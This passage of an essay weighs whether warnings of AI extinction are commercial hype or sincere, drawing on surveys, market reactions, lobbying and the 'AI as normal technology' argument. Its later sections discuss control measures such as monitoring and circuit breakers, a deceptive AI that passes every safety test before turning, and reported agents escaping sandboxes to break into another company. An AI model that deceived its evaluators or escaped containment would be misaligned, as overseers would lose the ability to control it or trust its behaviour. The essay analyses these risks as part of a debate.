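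The experiments tested ordinary readers, not the legislators and regulators whose attention critics also worried about. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, the experiments do count against the claim that the warnings distract individuals, but they leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

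The experiments give the hype charge some support, because the headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, though that is what they had just read. For the warnings to work as advertising, they would have to make readers think AI is better at the work it is sold to do. People warned that a dam may burst will think it more capable of flooding the valley, but they won't conclude that it generates more electricity. The second experiment included a question about how powerful people thought AI was, which comes closer to testing the advertising claim, but the main article doesn't report the answers.

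Warnings seem to have more effect on people who know little about the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares was promoting his book, so the figures are weak evidence about the public. Still, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that AI experts barely changed their opinions after reading articles about safety.

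Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing how an extinction warning affects what investors or business customers would pay. The closest evidence is a 1996 study by the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, which found that warning labels made people more interested in violent television programmes. Companies may respond differently, because buying dangerous software could lose them their customers' data, a far greater risk than watching an unpleasant programme.

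### Share prices and share sales

If frightening people helped sell AI, AI shares should have done well in mid-September 2026. On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed with him.

On Monday, AI shares fell around the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 3%, its rival Intel fell 6%, and SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%. European technology shares fell 2.3%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026).

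*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that some shares rose that morning, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, up almost 2% and Microsoft up 1.6%. Nvidia depends on the construction of data centres, but the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that companies like Alphabet and Microsoft could stop building them if progress slowed and collect the profits from those they already had.

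One day of trading is weak evidence. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. Amodei's essay also combined a warning with a proposal to slow down, so investors may have sold because they expected less spending on chips, whatever they thought about extinction. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public, so the prices don't measure what either company gained or lost.

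Their plans for going public went in opposite directions. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO and said OpenAI would not hold one in 2026. If the warnings caused this delay, they were expensive for OpenAI. But it was also a poor year for new shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reported that, apart from two record-breaking companies, newly listed firms had lost 4% on average.

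Anthropic went ahead. The same article says the safety concerns did not seem to have discouraged prospective investors, who thought the company was worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026). On the day Amodei's essay helped push Nvidia's shares down, Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic (International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*).

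Anthropic's expected value doubled during five months of warnings, which a critic could cite as evidence that the warnings helped the company, but its revenue had grown even faster. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* puts revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier, with more than 1,900 customers each bringing in at least $1 million over twelve months. Investors would have noticed that growth even if Amodei had never mentioned danger.

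In its filing to go public, Anthropic told investors it expected models able to outdo top human experts to be widely available "within a few years", and it listed misuse and loss of control among the risks. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Belief in something like superintelligence almost certainly helps it raise money. But it could have made that prediction without the warnings, and nobody has shown that the warnings raised the price investors paid.

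### Lobbying for and against binding rules

AI companies have often opposed strict rules, which a company that spread fear to win such rules would presumably support. In 2023, while Altman was publicly asking for regulation, *TIME* reported from documents it had obtained that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk.

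In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill with the shutdown switch, although Altman and the head of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for a milder version, got many of its changes, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which California passed in September 2025. That law mainly requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks.

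Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, published in January 2026, argues that Amodei asks for too little. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, yet he wanted to start with transparency laws and add binding ones later. SB 53, California's transparency law, had come nearly three years after ChatGPT. The article also accuses Anthropic of weakening bills, and warns that such timid proposals make it easy to dismiss Amodei as a chief executive raising false alarms.

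A large company could support even a weak rule out of self-interest. If the rule only requires it to publish safety plans it has already written, the company loses little and looks responsible. But such a rule would not keep many competitors out, so the company's support for it is weak evidence of regulatory capture.

Luria revived that accusation in September, telling the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now big enough to encourage regulation, shape it and so prevent competition. This would be hard to dismiss if they had proposed a licence that only they could afford, but Amodei's main proposal was for independent monitors, which Anthropic promised to accept at once and OpenAI said it would accept too. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that if the two companies slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up. Luria doubted that either company would slow down,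 because neither had announced a halt to training.

Companies also pay for the opposite message. Transformer reported that Google and Meta had started a political fund in California with $10 million to support "pragmatic" candidates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) found that after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders and political groups promoted the idea that safety warnings were a paid "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation. Johnston runs a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and admits that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Both the warnings and the claim that they are hype therefore have commercial sponsors, which is a good reason to judge each on other evidence.

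### Alexander's rebuttal and the surveys

In October 2026, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made the fullest case that the warnings are sincere. He called the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He argued that experts without ties to big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He is not neutral, since he helped write the AI 2027 scenario.

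His evidence about experts begins with the 2024 survey of AI researchers, which he reports accurately. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed Hungarian account, gives 51% where he says "over half" and confirms his figure that 72% wanted more safety research. But only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer.

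Respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that their estimates ran from 1% at the lower quartile to 25% at the upper, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster and 34% chose slower.

The survey shows that the fear is widespread outside the companies, though not that academics are as worried as company staff. The organisers thought that frontier labs were under-represented because they now publish so little. The fear is also older than the companies' products. In the 2016 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. The median answer to a slightly different question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

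Critics can fairly reply that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about other problems. But Alexander's "just as concerned" makes the field sound more uniform than it is.

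His list of independent experts also needs correcting. Astral Codex Ten says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before resigning in 2023. It also lists Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, among people who left OpenAI. He left in 2021, but by November 2026 Mother Jones described him as a current member of OpenAI's board.

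Christiano's position doesn't make him insincere. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He later saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Few boards would want a member to tell customers that. Even so, he no longer counts as an outsider to the industry.

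A better objection to Alexander's list is that the people on it may not be independent of one another, even if they are independent of the companies. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Many friends can sign a warning because they share the same mistaken argument. This objection weakens the list more than it weakens the survey, which went to thousands of authors from six conferences and journals.

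### Whether company leaders mean it

Alexander's evidence about dates is more convincing. Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and asked governments to regulate it.

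Two of Alexander's examples are weaker than he suggests. Emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk in May 2015, only three months after Altman's warning. Alexander also says that Musk had no business ventures in AI when he first spoke out in 2014, but Musk had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Musk said he invested to keep an eye on the technology. Amodei's example doesn't have this problem, and it alone refutes the idea that AI companies invented the fear to sell their products.

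Critics can answer that a sincere belief may become useful later, as in a *New Yorker* story that Astral Codex Ten repeats. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley says Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. A company can employ both people who fear AI and people who see commercial value in that fear, but outsiders will hear only one public statement.

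Looking for a financial motive may also miss a desire for power. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company but arranged to keep 50.1% of the votes, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. Someone who sincerely believes that careful people must build superintelligence first has a reason to want power, even without wanting to get rich. Lazar and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, and Alexander's evidence of sincerity does not answer it.

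Some employees accept that the public should be wary of people like them. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after Coxon resigned. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and told Reuters that the companies could stop without waiting for one another. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

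The events of September give some support to Alexander's last claim, that the plot would be foolish. They suggest that warning of extinction is a risky way to sell more software to offices. A senator proposed to ban the product, OpenAI postponed its IPO, and Trump, whose government would have to write any favourable federal rules, denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

But businesses do try foolish things, and most of the better critics don't allege a plot. Marcus, for instance, says the warnings enrich AI companies by accident. A warning can also hurt the industry but help one company, if customers most trust the firm that talks most about danger.

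*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Arvind Narayanan co-writes, complains that few people consider that the warnings might be sincere but wrong, and bad for safety. Critics who take this position can drop the question of motive. The article agrees that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and cyberattacks, and argues that they should prepare whether or not superintelligence is coming. Alexander's arguments are all about whether people mean what they say, so they don't count against the view that the warnings are sincere but wrong. Anyone who holds that view still has to explain where the argument that AI threatens extinction goes wrong.

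## Whether the two criticisms are consistent

A critic who said in 2015 that superintelligence was centuries away, and in 2023 that companies were exaggerating AI to make money, might seem to have swapped one excuse for another. Between them, the two criticisms make four claims:

- Superintelligence is impossible or very far off.
- Extinction warnings make AI seem more capable than it is.
- AI companies gain from the warnings.
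- AI companies give the warnings because they gain from them.

These claims don't contradict one another. Suppose that superintelligence is three hundred years away, and that the head of an AI company says next year's model might end civilisation because he expects the warning to impress investors, and it does. All four claims would then be true. A critic who argued in 2015 that superintelligence was far off could add the other three later without retracting the first.

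None of the claims proves the others, though. MIRI's case for starting safety work early holds even if superintelligence is centuries off, so someone can believe it is remote and still give a warning without exaggerating. If superintelligence were ten years away, a company could still exaggerate by saying its current chatbot was about to take over the world. And a company can gain from a warning it gave for other reasons, as Marcus thinks AI companies have.

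### What "exaggerate" takes for granted

A critic who calls a claim exaggerated needs some idea of the truth. If an engineer says that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, a critic who calls this hype must think the real figure is lower, and ought to be able to say why. Extinction warnings are harder to judge because they are mostly about machines that don't exist yet. To call them hype, a critic needs to know what today's models can do and also to forecast that the dangerous machines are not coming, or not soon. People who objected to the warnings in 2015 were making the same forecast.

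Ng and Brooks gave reasons for their forecasts that superintelligence was far off, such as the limited supply of labelled data and the failure of any program to understand a page of code. Some of those reasons have not held up, but readers could check them. People who call the warnings hype often rely on the same forecast without defending it.

For example, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender telling the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". That fairly describes claims about a model that outsiders can't test. But an unsubstantiated claim may still be true, and the complaint no longer applies once the company supplies evidence, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that autumn with their computer-checked proofs. Bender argues for her low opinion of language models in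 the paper on stochastic parrots. Anyone who repeats her verdict without that argument, or a better one, is assuming what they need to show.

A critic can avoid forecasting by criticizing only claims about existing products. The pause letter's description of AI in 2023 was such a claim, and so was Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. People can check these claims by testing the model. The result may embarrass the company, but it would be little evidence of whether a later system could cause extinction.

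### True warnings that sell things

A company that makes smoke alarms profits from warning people that house fires kill, and the warning is true. Likewise, a critic who proves that extinction warnings attract investors has given no evidence that the warnings are false.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) listed the premises of the popular argument that extinction warnings are a distraction, and tested each one. One premise, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, is hard to prove. They noted that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have both attracted investors and caused alarm.

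One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers wary of interested parties may want to consider this, but they can judge the point about ChatGPT without knowing where he works.

The comparison with smoke alarms fails in one important way, because the people who sell alarms don't start fires. In their 2023 reply to the extinction statement, Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". This is a good reason not to let AI companies write their own rules. The reason is stronger if the danger is real, so it fits poorly with the claim that the danger is hype.

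### When companies were reassuring

Several of the early dismissals came from people in the industry. Ng worked for Baidu, and Brooks was selling robots. Asked in 2016 about AI causing extinction, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. If commercial interest explains what people in the industry say, it seems to have favoured reassurance in those years.

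Other industries have usually played down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives did so, and AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* observes that even the nuclear industry has always minimised the risk of catastrophe. A critic who says AI companies play up the risks of their products therefore has to explain why they would behave differently.

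One explanation is that AI companies began selling something else. Baidu's customers did not need to believe in superintelligence to buy advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic later asked investors for enormous sums to build general AI, and investors will pay more for a technology if they think it will be very powerful. On this account, companies acted in their own interest in both periods, but what was in their interest changed with what they sold.

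This is plausible, and it would explain why Ng and Altman said such different things while each spoke in his employer's interest. But it doesn't explain where the fear came from, since Altman and Amodei had expressed it before they had AI companies to finance. It also doesn't easily explain why companies that make similar products say different things about them. A LessWrong post, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, points out that Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek don't talk about catastrophe the way OpenAI and Anthropic do. The post argues that if such talk worked as marketing, every company would have taken it up.

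That doesn't follow if a warning helps one firm at its rivals' expense. The post also counts Musk's company xAI among the companies that stay quiet, which is odd because Musk has been warning about AI since 2014.

AlgorithmWatch suggests another explanation, that companies warn about future dangers to make people worry less about present ones. It argues that such warnings made discrimination and deepfakes look like small problems when European politicians were discussing them in 2023. The two aims are consistent because they concern different dangers. But this explanation implies that companies would say little about the dangers of models they have already built, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was entirely about those dangers.

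### Evidence that could refute the charge

If critics say a company is protecting its product when it reassures people and promoting it when it alarms them, then nothing the company says can count against the charge of self-interest. Companies' actions can be interpreted in the same way. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that Anthropic was publicising a model that wasn't ready for release to build excitement before its IPO. Marcus later treated the release of a similar model as the last step in the same sales routine. If Anthropic had released the first model immediately, somebody would surely have accused it of putting revenue before safety. Any of these readings could be correct, but if self-interest explains withholding a model and releasing it equally well, neither action is evidence of self-interest.

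A better test is whether companies act in ways that the hype charge would not lead us to expect. A company that profits from fear should be happy for its staff to talk about the danger. Yet in July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues think this shows a company trying to limit discussion of harm. If true, the allegation is evidence against the simplest version of the hype charge, though a company might want to frighten people in its own words while keeping its staff quiet.

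People who lose money by giving a warning provide another kind of evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, was prepared to give up millions of dollars in OpenAI shares to speak freely. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that Coxon left after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any shares, so he had none in Anthropic to protect. The shares he later promised to donate presumably came from his time at OpenAI. Both men are strong evidence against the idea that everybody who warns of extinction does so for commercial gain. They are weaker evidence about their employers' motives, because a cynical company can employ sincere people.

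The timing of warnings might be better evidence of whether they are meant to attract investors. The LessWrong post mentions that Amodei published a very optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. This is only weak evidence that AI companies don't use fear to raise money, because optimism also attracts investors and the essay is a single example.

Someone could test the charge properly by deciding in advance what counts as a warning, listing every warning a company gave over several years, and checking whether they cluster before funding rounds. Internal messages would be better evidence. The charge would be directly supported if executives had discussed how much a frightening interview might raise the share price, and heavily undermined if they were more frightened in private than in public, as Coxon says many are.

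### Weak systems and serious harms

Critics who call AI overrated usually also say that it is already doing serious harm. Both claims can be true, because a weak system can do great damage if people trust it. They sound inconsistent because we expect a weak system to be fairly harmless.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives a good example of a program that was dangerous because it worked poorly but appeared to work well. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could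 partly rely on doctors having spotted the illness first.

The Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested over a mistranslated "good morning" was the victim of a similar mistake. Swoboda and colleagues quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who blames many of AI's risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". If he is right, people who exaggerate what AI can do add to its harms, and a critic can consistently object to both the exaggeration and the harms.

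Bender also mentions environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. These harms don't depend on how well AI works. A data centre uses as much electricity to produce a wrong answer as a right one, and a company can underpay the people who label its data whether or not the model is useful.

Other harms do require ability. A hacking program that can't find flaws in software doesn't threaten a bank. Job loss is a less clear case, since a publisher might replace an illustrator with a program that draws worse but costs almost nothing. But a critic can't consistently say that AI is incapable of professional work and that it will soon do that work well enough to make professionals unnecessary. Anyone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons has also accepted that some of AI's abilities are real.

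Some critics go on to argue that if careless and malicious people cause the harm, governments should deal with those people and needn't spend much on preventing a machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is no reason not to do both. They also point out that the argument can become empty, because somebody builds and runs every AI system, so a determined critic can describe any disaster as a human failure. Ng and LeCun's comments on the break-in at Hugging Face come close to doing this. Engineers did build the leaky sandboxes, but that doesn't show whether they can build secure ones for cleverer agents.

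### What a motive can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* risks this fallacy when it traces the idea of superintelligence to Isaac Asimov's stories, the computer HAL 9000 and "particular corridors of power". Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the moon a century before anyone went there, so an idea's origin in fiction doesn't show that it is impossible. The article also says that the idea has little to do with any scientific consensus. This is a different kind of objection, and a fair one, because surveys of researchers can test it.

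People on the other side have made the same complaint. In October 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #189* that opponents were trying to stop the run of resignations and warnings mainly by personally attacking anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists.

But motives matter when we have to take somebody's word. Most people can't assess Bostrom's argument or inspect an unreleased model, so they reasonably ask who is giving the warning and why. A hypothetical calculation shows how much difference the answer should make.

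Suppose that 100 of 1,000 potentially dangerous technologies really are extremely dangerous. Before hearing any warnings, we should give each one a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the makers of dangerous technologies warn the public 90% of the time, and the makers of safe ones do so 30% of the time, we will hear 90 true warnings and 270 false ones. Since 90 of the 360 warnings are true, a warning should raise our estimate from 10% to 25%.

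Now suppose that false alarms are profitable, so makers of safe technologies raise them 80% of the time. We still hear 90 true warnings, but also 720 false ones. Only 90 of the 810 warnings are true, or about 11%, so hearing one barely changes our original estimate of the danger.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate of danger after a warning |
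|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% |

Discounting the witness removes the reason to raise the estimate, but it gives no reason to go below 10%. If a car salesman tells you that the brakes on your old car are about to fail, you may ignore him, but you haven't learned that the brakes are fine. Critics who go from "they would say that" to "so there is no danger" need a further argument for that conclusion.

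The last row of the table shows when that step would be justified. If companies were *less* likely to warn about real dangers than imaginary ones, a warning would be mildly reassuring. This isn't absurd, since tobacco companies kept quiet about a real danger, and one could argue that a company with a lethal product would never joke about it in interviews. But a critic would need evidence that AI companies behave this way, and even then the estimate falls only to 5%, which is still a high chance of extinction.

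The starting figure of 10% is invented, and some people distrust all such numbers. *At a glance*, the index of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, lists a 2024 essay arguing that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. But the result doesn't depend on the starting figure. If we start at 1%, the credible warning raises it to about 3% and the self-interested one to 1.1%.

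Other witnesses can also make up for an unreliable one. If our estimate is 11% after hearing from a company, and a professor with nothing to sell and a false-alarm rate of 30% then gives the same warning, the estimate rises to 27%. This assumes that the professor reached the conclusion independently, which is uncertain in a field as small as AI safety. The same discount applies to reassurances from people with a stake, such as LeCun's while he worked for Meta.

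### The critics as individuals

The two criticisms may be consistent even if some of the people making them aren't. Ng has made both, and there is nothing wrong with that, but researchers have since found some of the ideas he had said were missing. He therefore needed to give readers a new reason to think superintelligence was far off. He gave one in 2023 when he complained that the extinction scenarios were too vague, but his remarks about companies' motives have no bearing on how far off it is.

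Brooks has mostly kept to his first argument. Bender and Gebru came from a different field, and their objection to extinction warnings grew out of their research on language models. They had no forecast from 2015 to abandon. So the change from "too far off" to "hype" happened partly because journalists were quoting different people, and it would be unfair to accuse Bender of inconsistency because Ng had made a different argument.

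Others did change their minds, or at least their emphasis. By 2023 Schmidt was saying that AI posed an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious people than of a superintelligence. In his piece on "doom trolling", Newport told AI companies to stop pretending to be the reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. By September 2026 he had concluded that their belief in superintelligence was sincere. Both claims could be true, since people can sincerely believe they are building a superintelligence and still pretend to be reluctant.

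Suspicion is reasonable when someone's conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing. This applies to people who warn of AI extinction as well as to their critics. In 2014, many of those giving warnings feared a single program rewriting itself, and some now fear swarms of language-model agents. They should be able to explain which parts of the old argument still hold.

### AI as normal technology

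Narayanan was one of the three people who questioned the interests of the industry leaders who signed the 2023 extinction statement. The argument he later made with Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* is better because it doesn't need any claim about motives.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe technologies like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so and remained under human control. It separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products companies build with it and from the slow process of people learning to use those products well. Each stage has its own speed limits. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American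 adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, whose superintelligence could act without waiting for people to adopt it, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. They think "superintelligence" is too confused an idea to be useful, and prefer to distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gains power, which they think people can prevent.

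Bostrom's followers mostly expect efforts to restrict a powerful AI system to fail, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict it, using methods from ordinary engineering. They would give it access only to what it needs for the job, monitor it, and install the equivalent of a circuit breaker that cuts it off when something goes wrong. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

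They apply this to the paperclip example. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory, because people trust a system with large tasks only after it has proved reliable on small ones.

This account of how companies adopt machinery is sensible, but a machine that only pretended to be safe, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would pass every test. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. Swoboda and colleagues are more pessimistic about a similar argument. They distinguish opportunities to intervene before a superintelligence exists from later ones, and doubt that the later ones would help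 much against a system that plans and persuades far better than people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this assumes the machine will be much better than people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. So the disagreement is again about Ernest Davis's old question of how much power intelligence can give.

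The argument that AI is a normal technology has held up better than the charge of hype because it doesn't require AI to be weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, said that readers who had warmed to the argument after GPT-5's disappointing launch had misunderstood it. It added that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against the argument. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't affect it.

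The drawback is that it becomes hard to say what would refute it. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which Good described in 1965. In August 2026 they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect agents to be able to do it within about a year.

The sandbox escapes are a more immediate difficulty. The guide says that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI had the expertise and good reason to contain its agents, but they still broke into another company. Newport would call this recklessness, and a more careful company might have contained them. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, with some help from regulation, to make companies careful, and competition seems to have made OpenAI less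 careful in this case. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large exception.

None of this depends on whether Altman or Amodei is sincere. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them. His opponents sometimes do bring up motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to feeling the same way. That may explain why people share the essay, but it is not an objection to the essay's argument, just as Anthropic's IPO is not an objection to Bostrom's.

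The disagreement matters for policy because a measure that protects against one danger can make the other worse. Keeping powerful models in a few well-guarded hands makes sense if superintelligence is the threat, but it would be a mistake if the threat is people using AI to gain power over others. In that case, governments should spread the technology and strengthen whatever it might be used to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this second approach, which they call resilience, though they admit that it could help release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they defended resilience against a critic who shared their view of the economy but wanted to restrict what companies could release, because he feared AI's growing abilities in hacking and biology. They also acknowledged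 that governments had so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.
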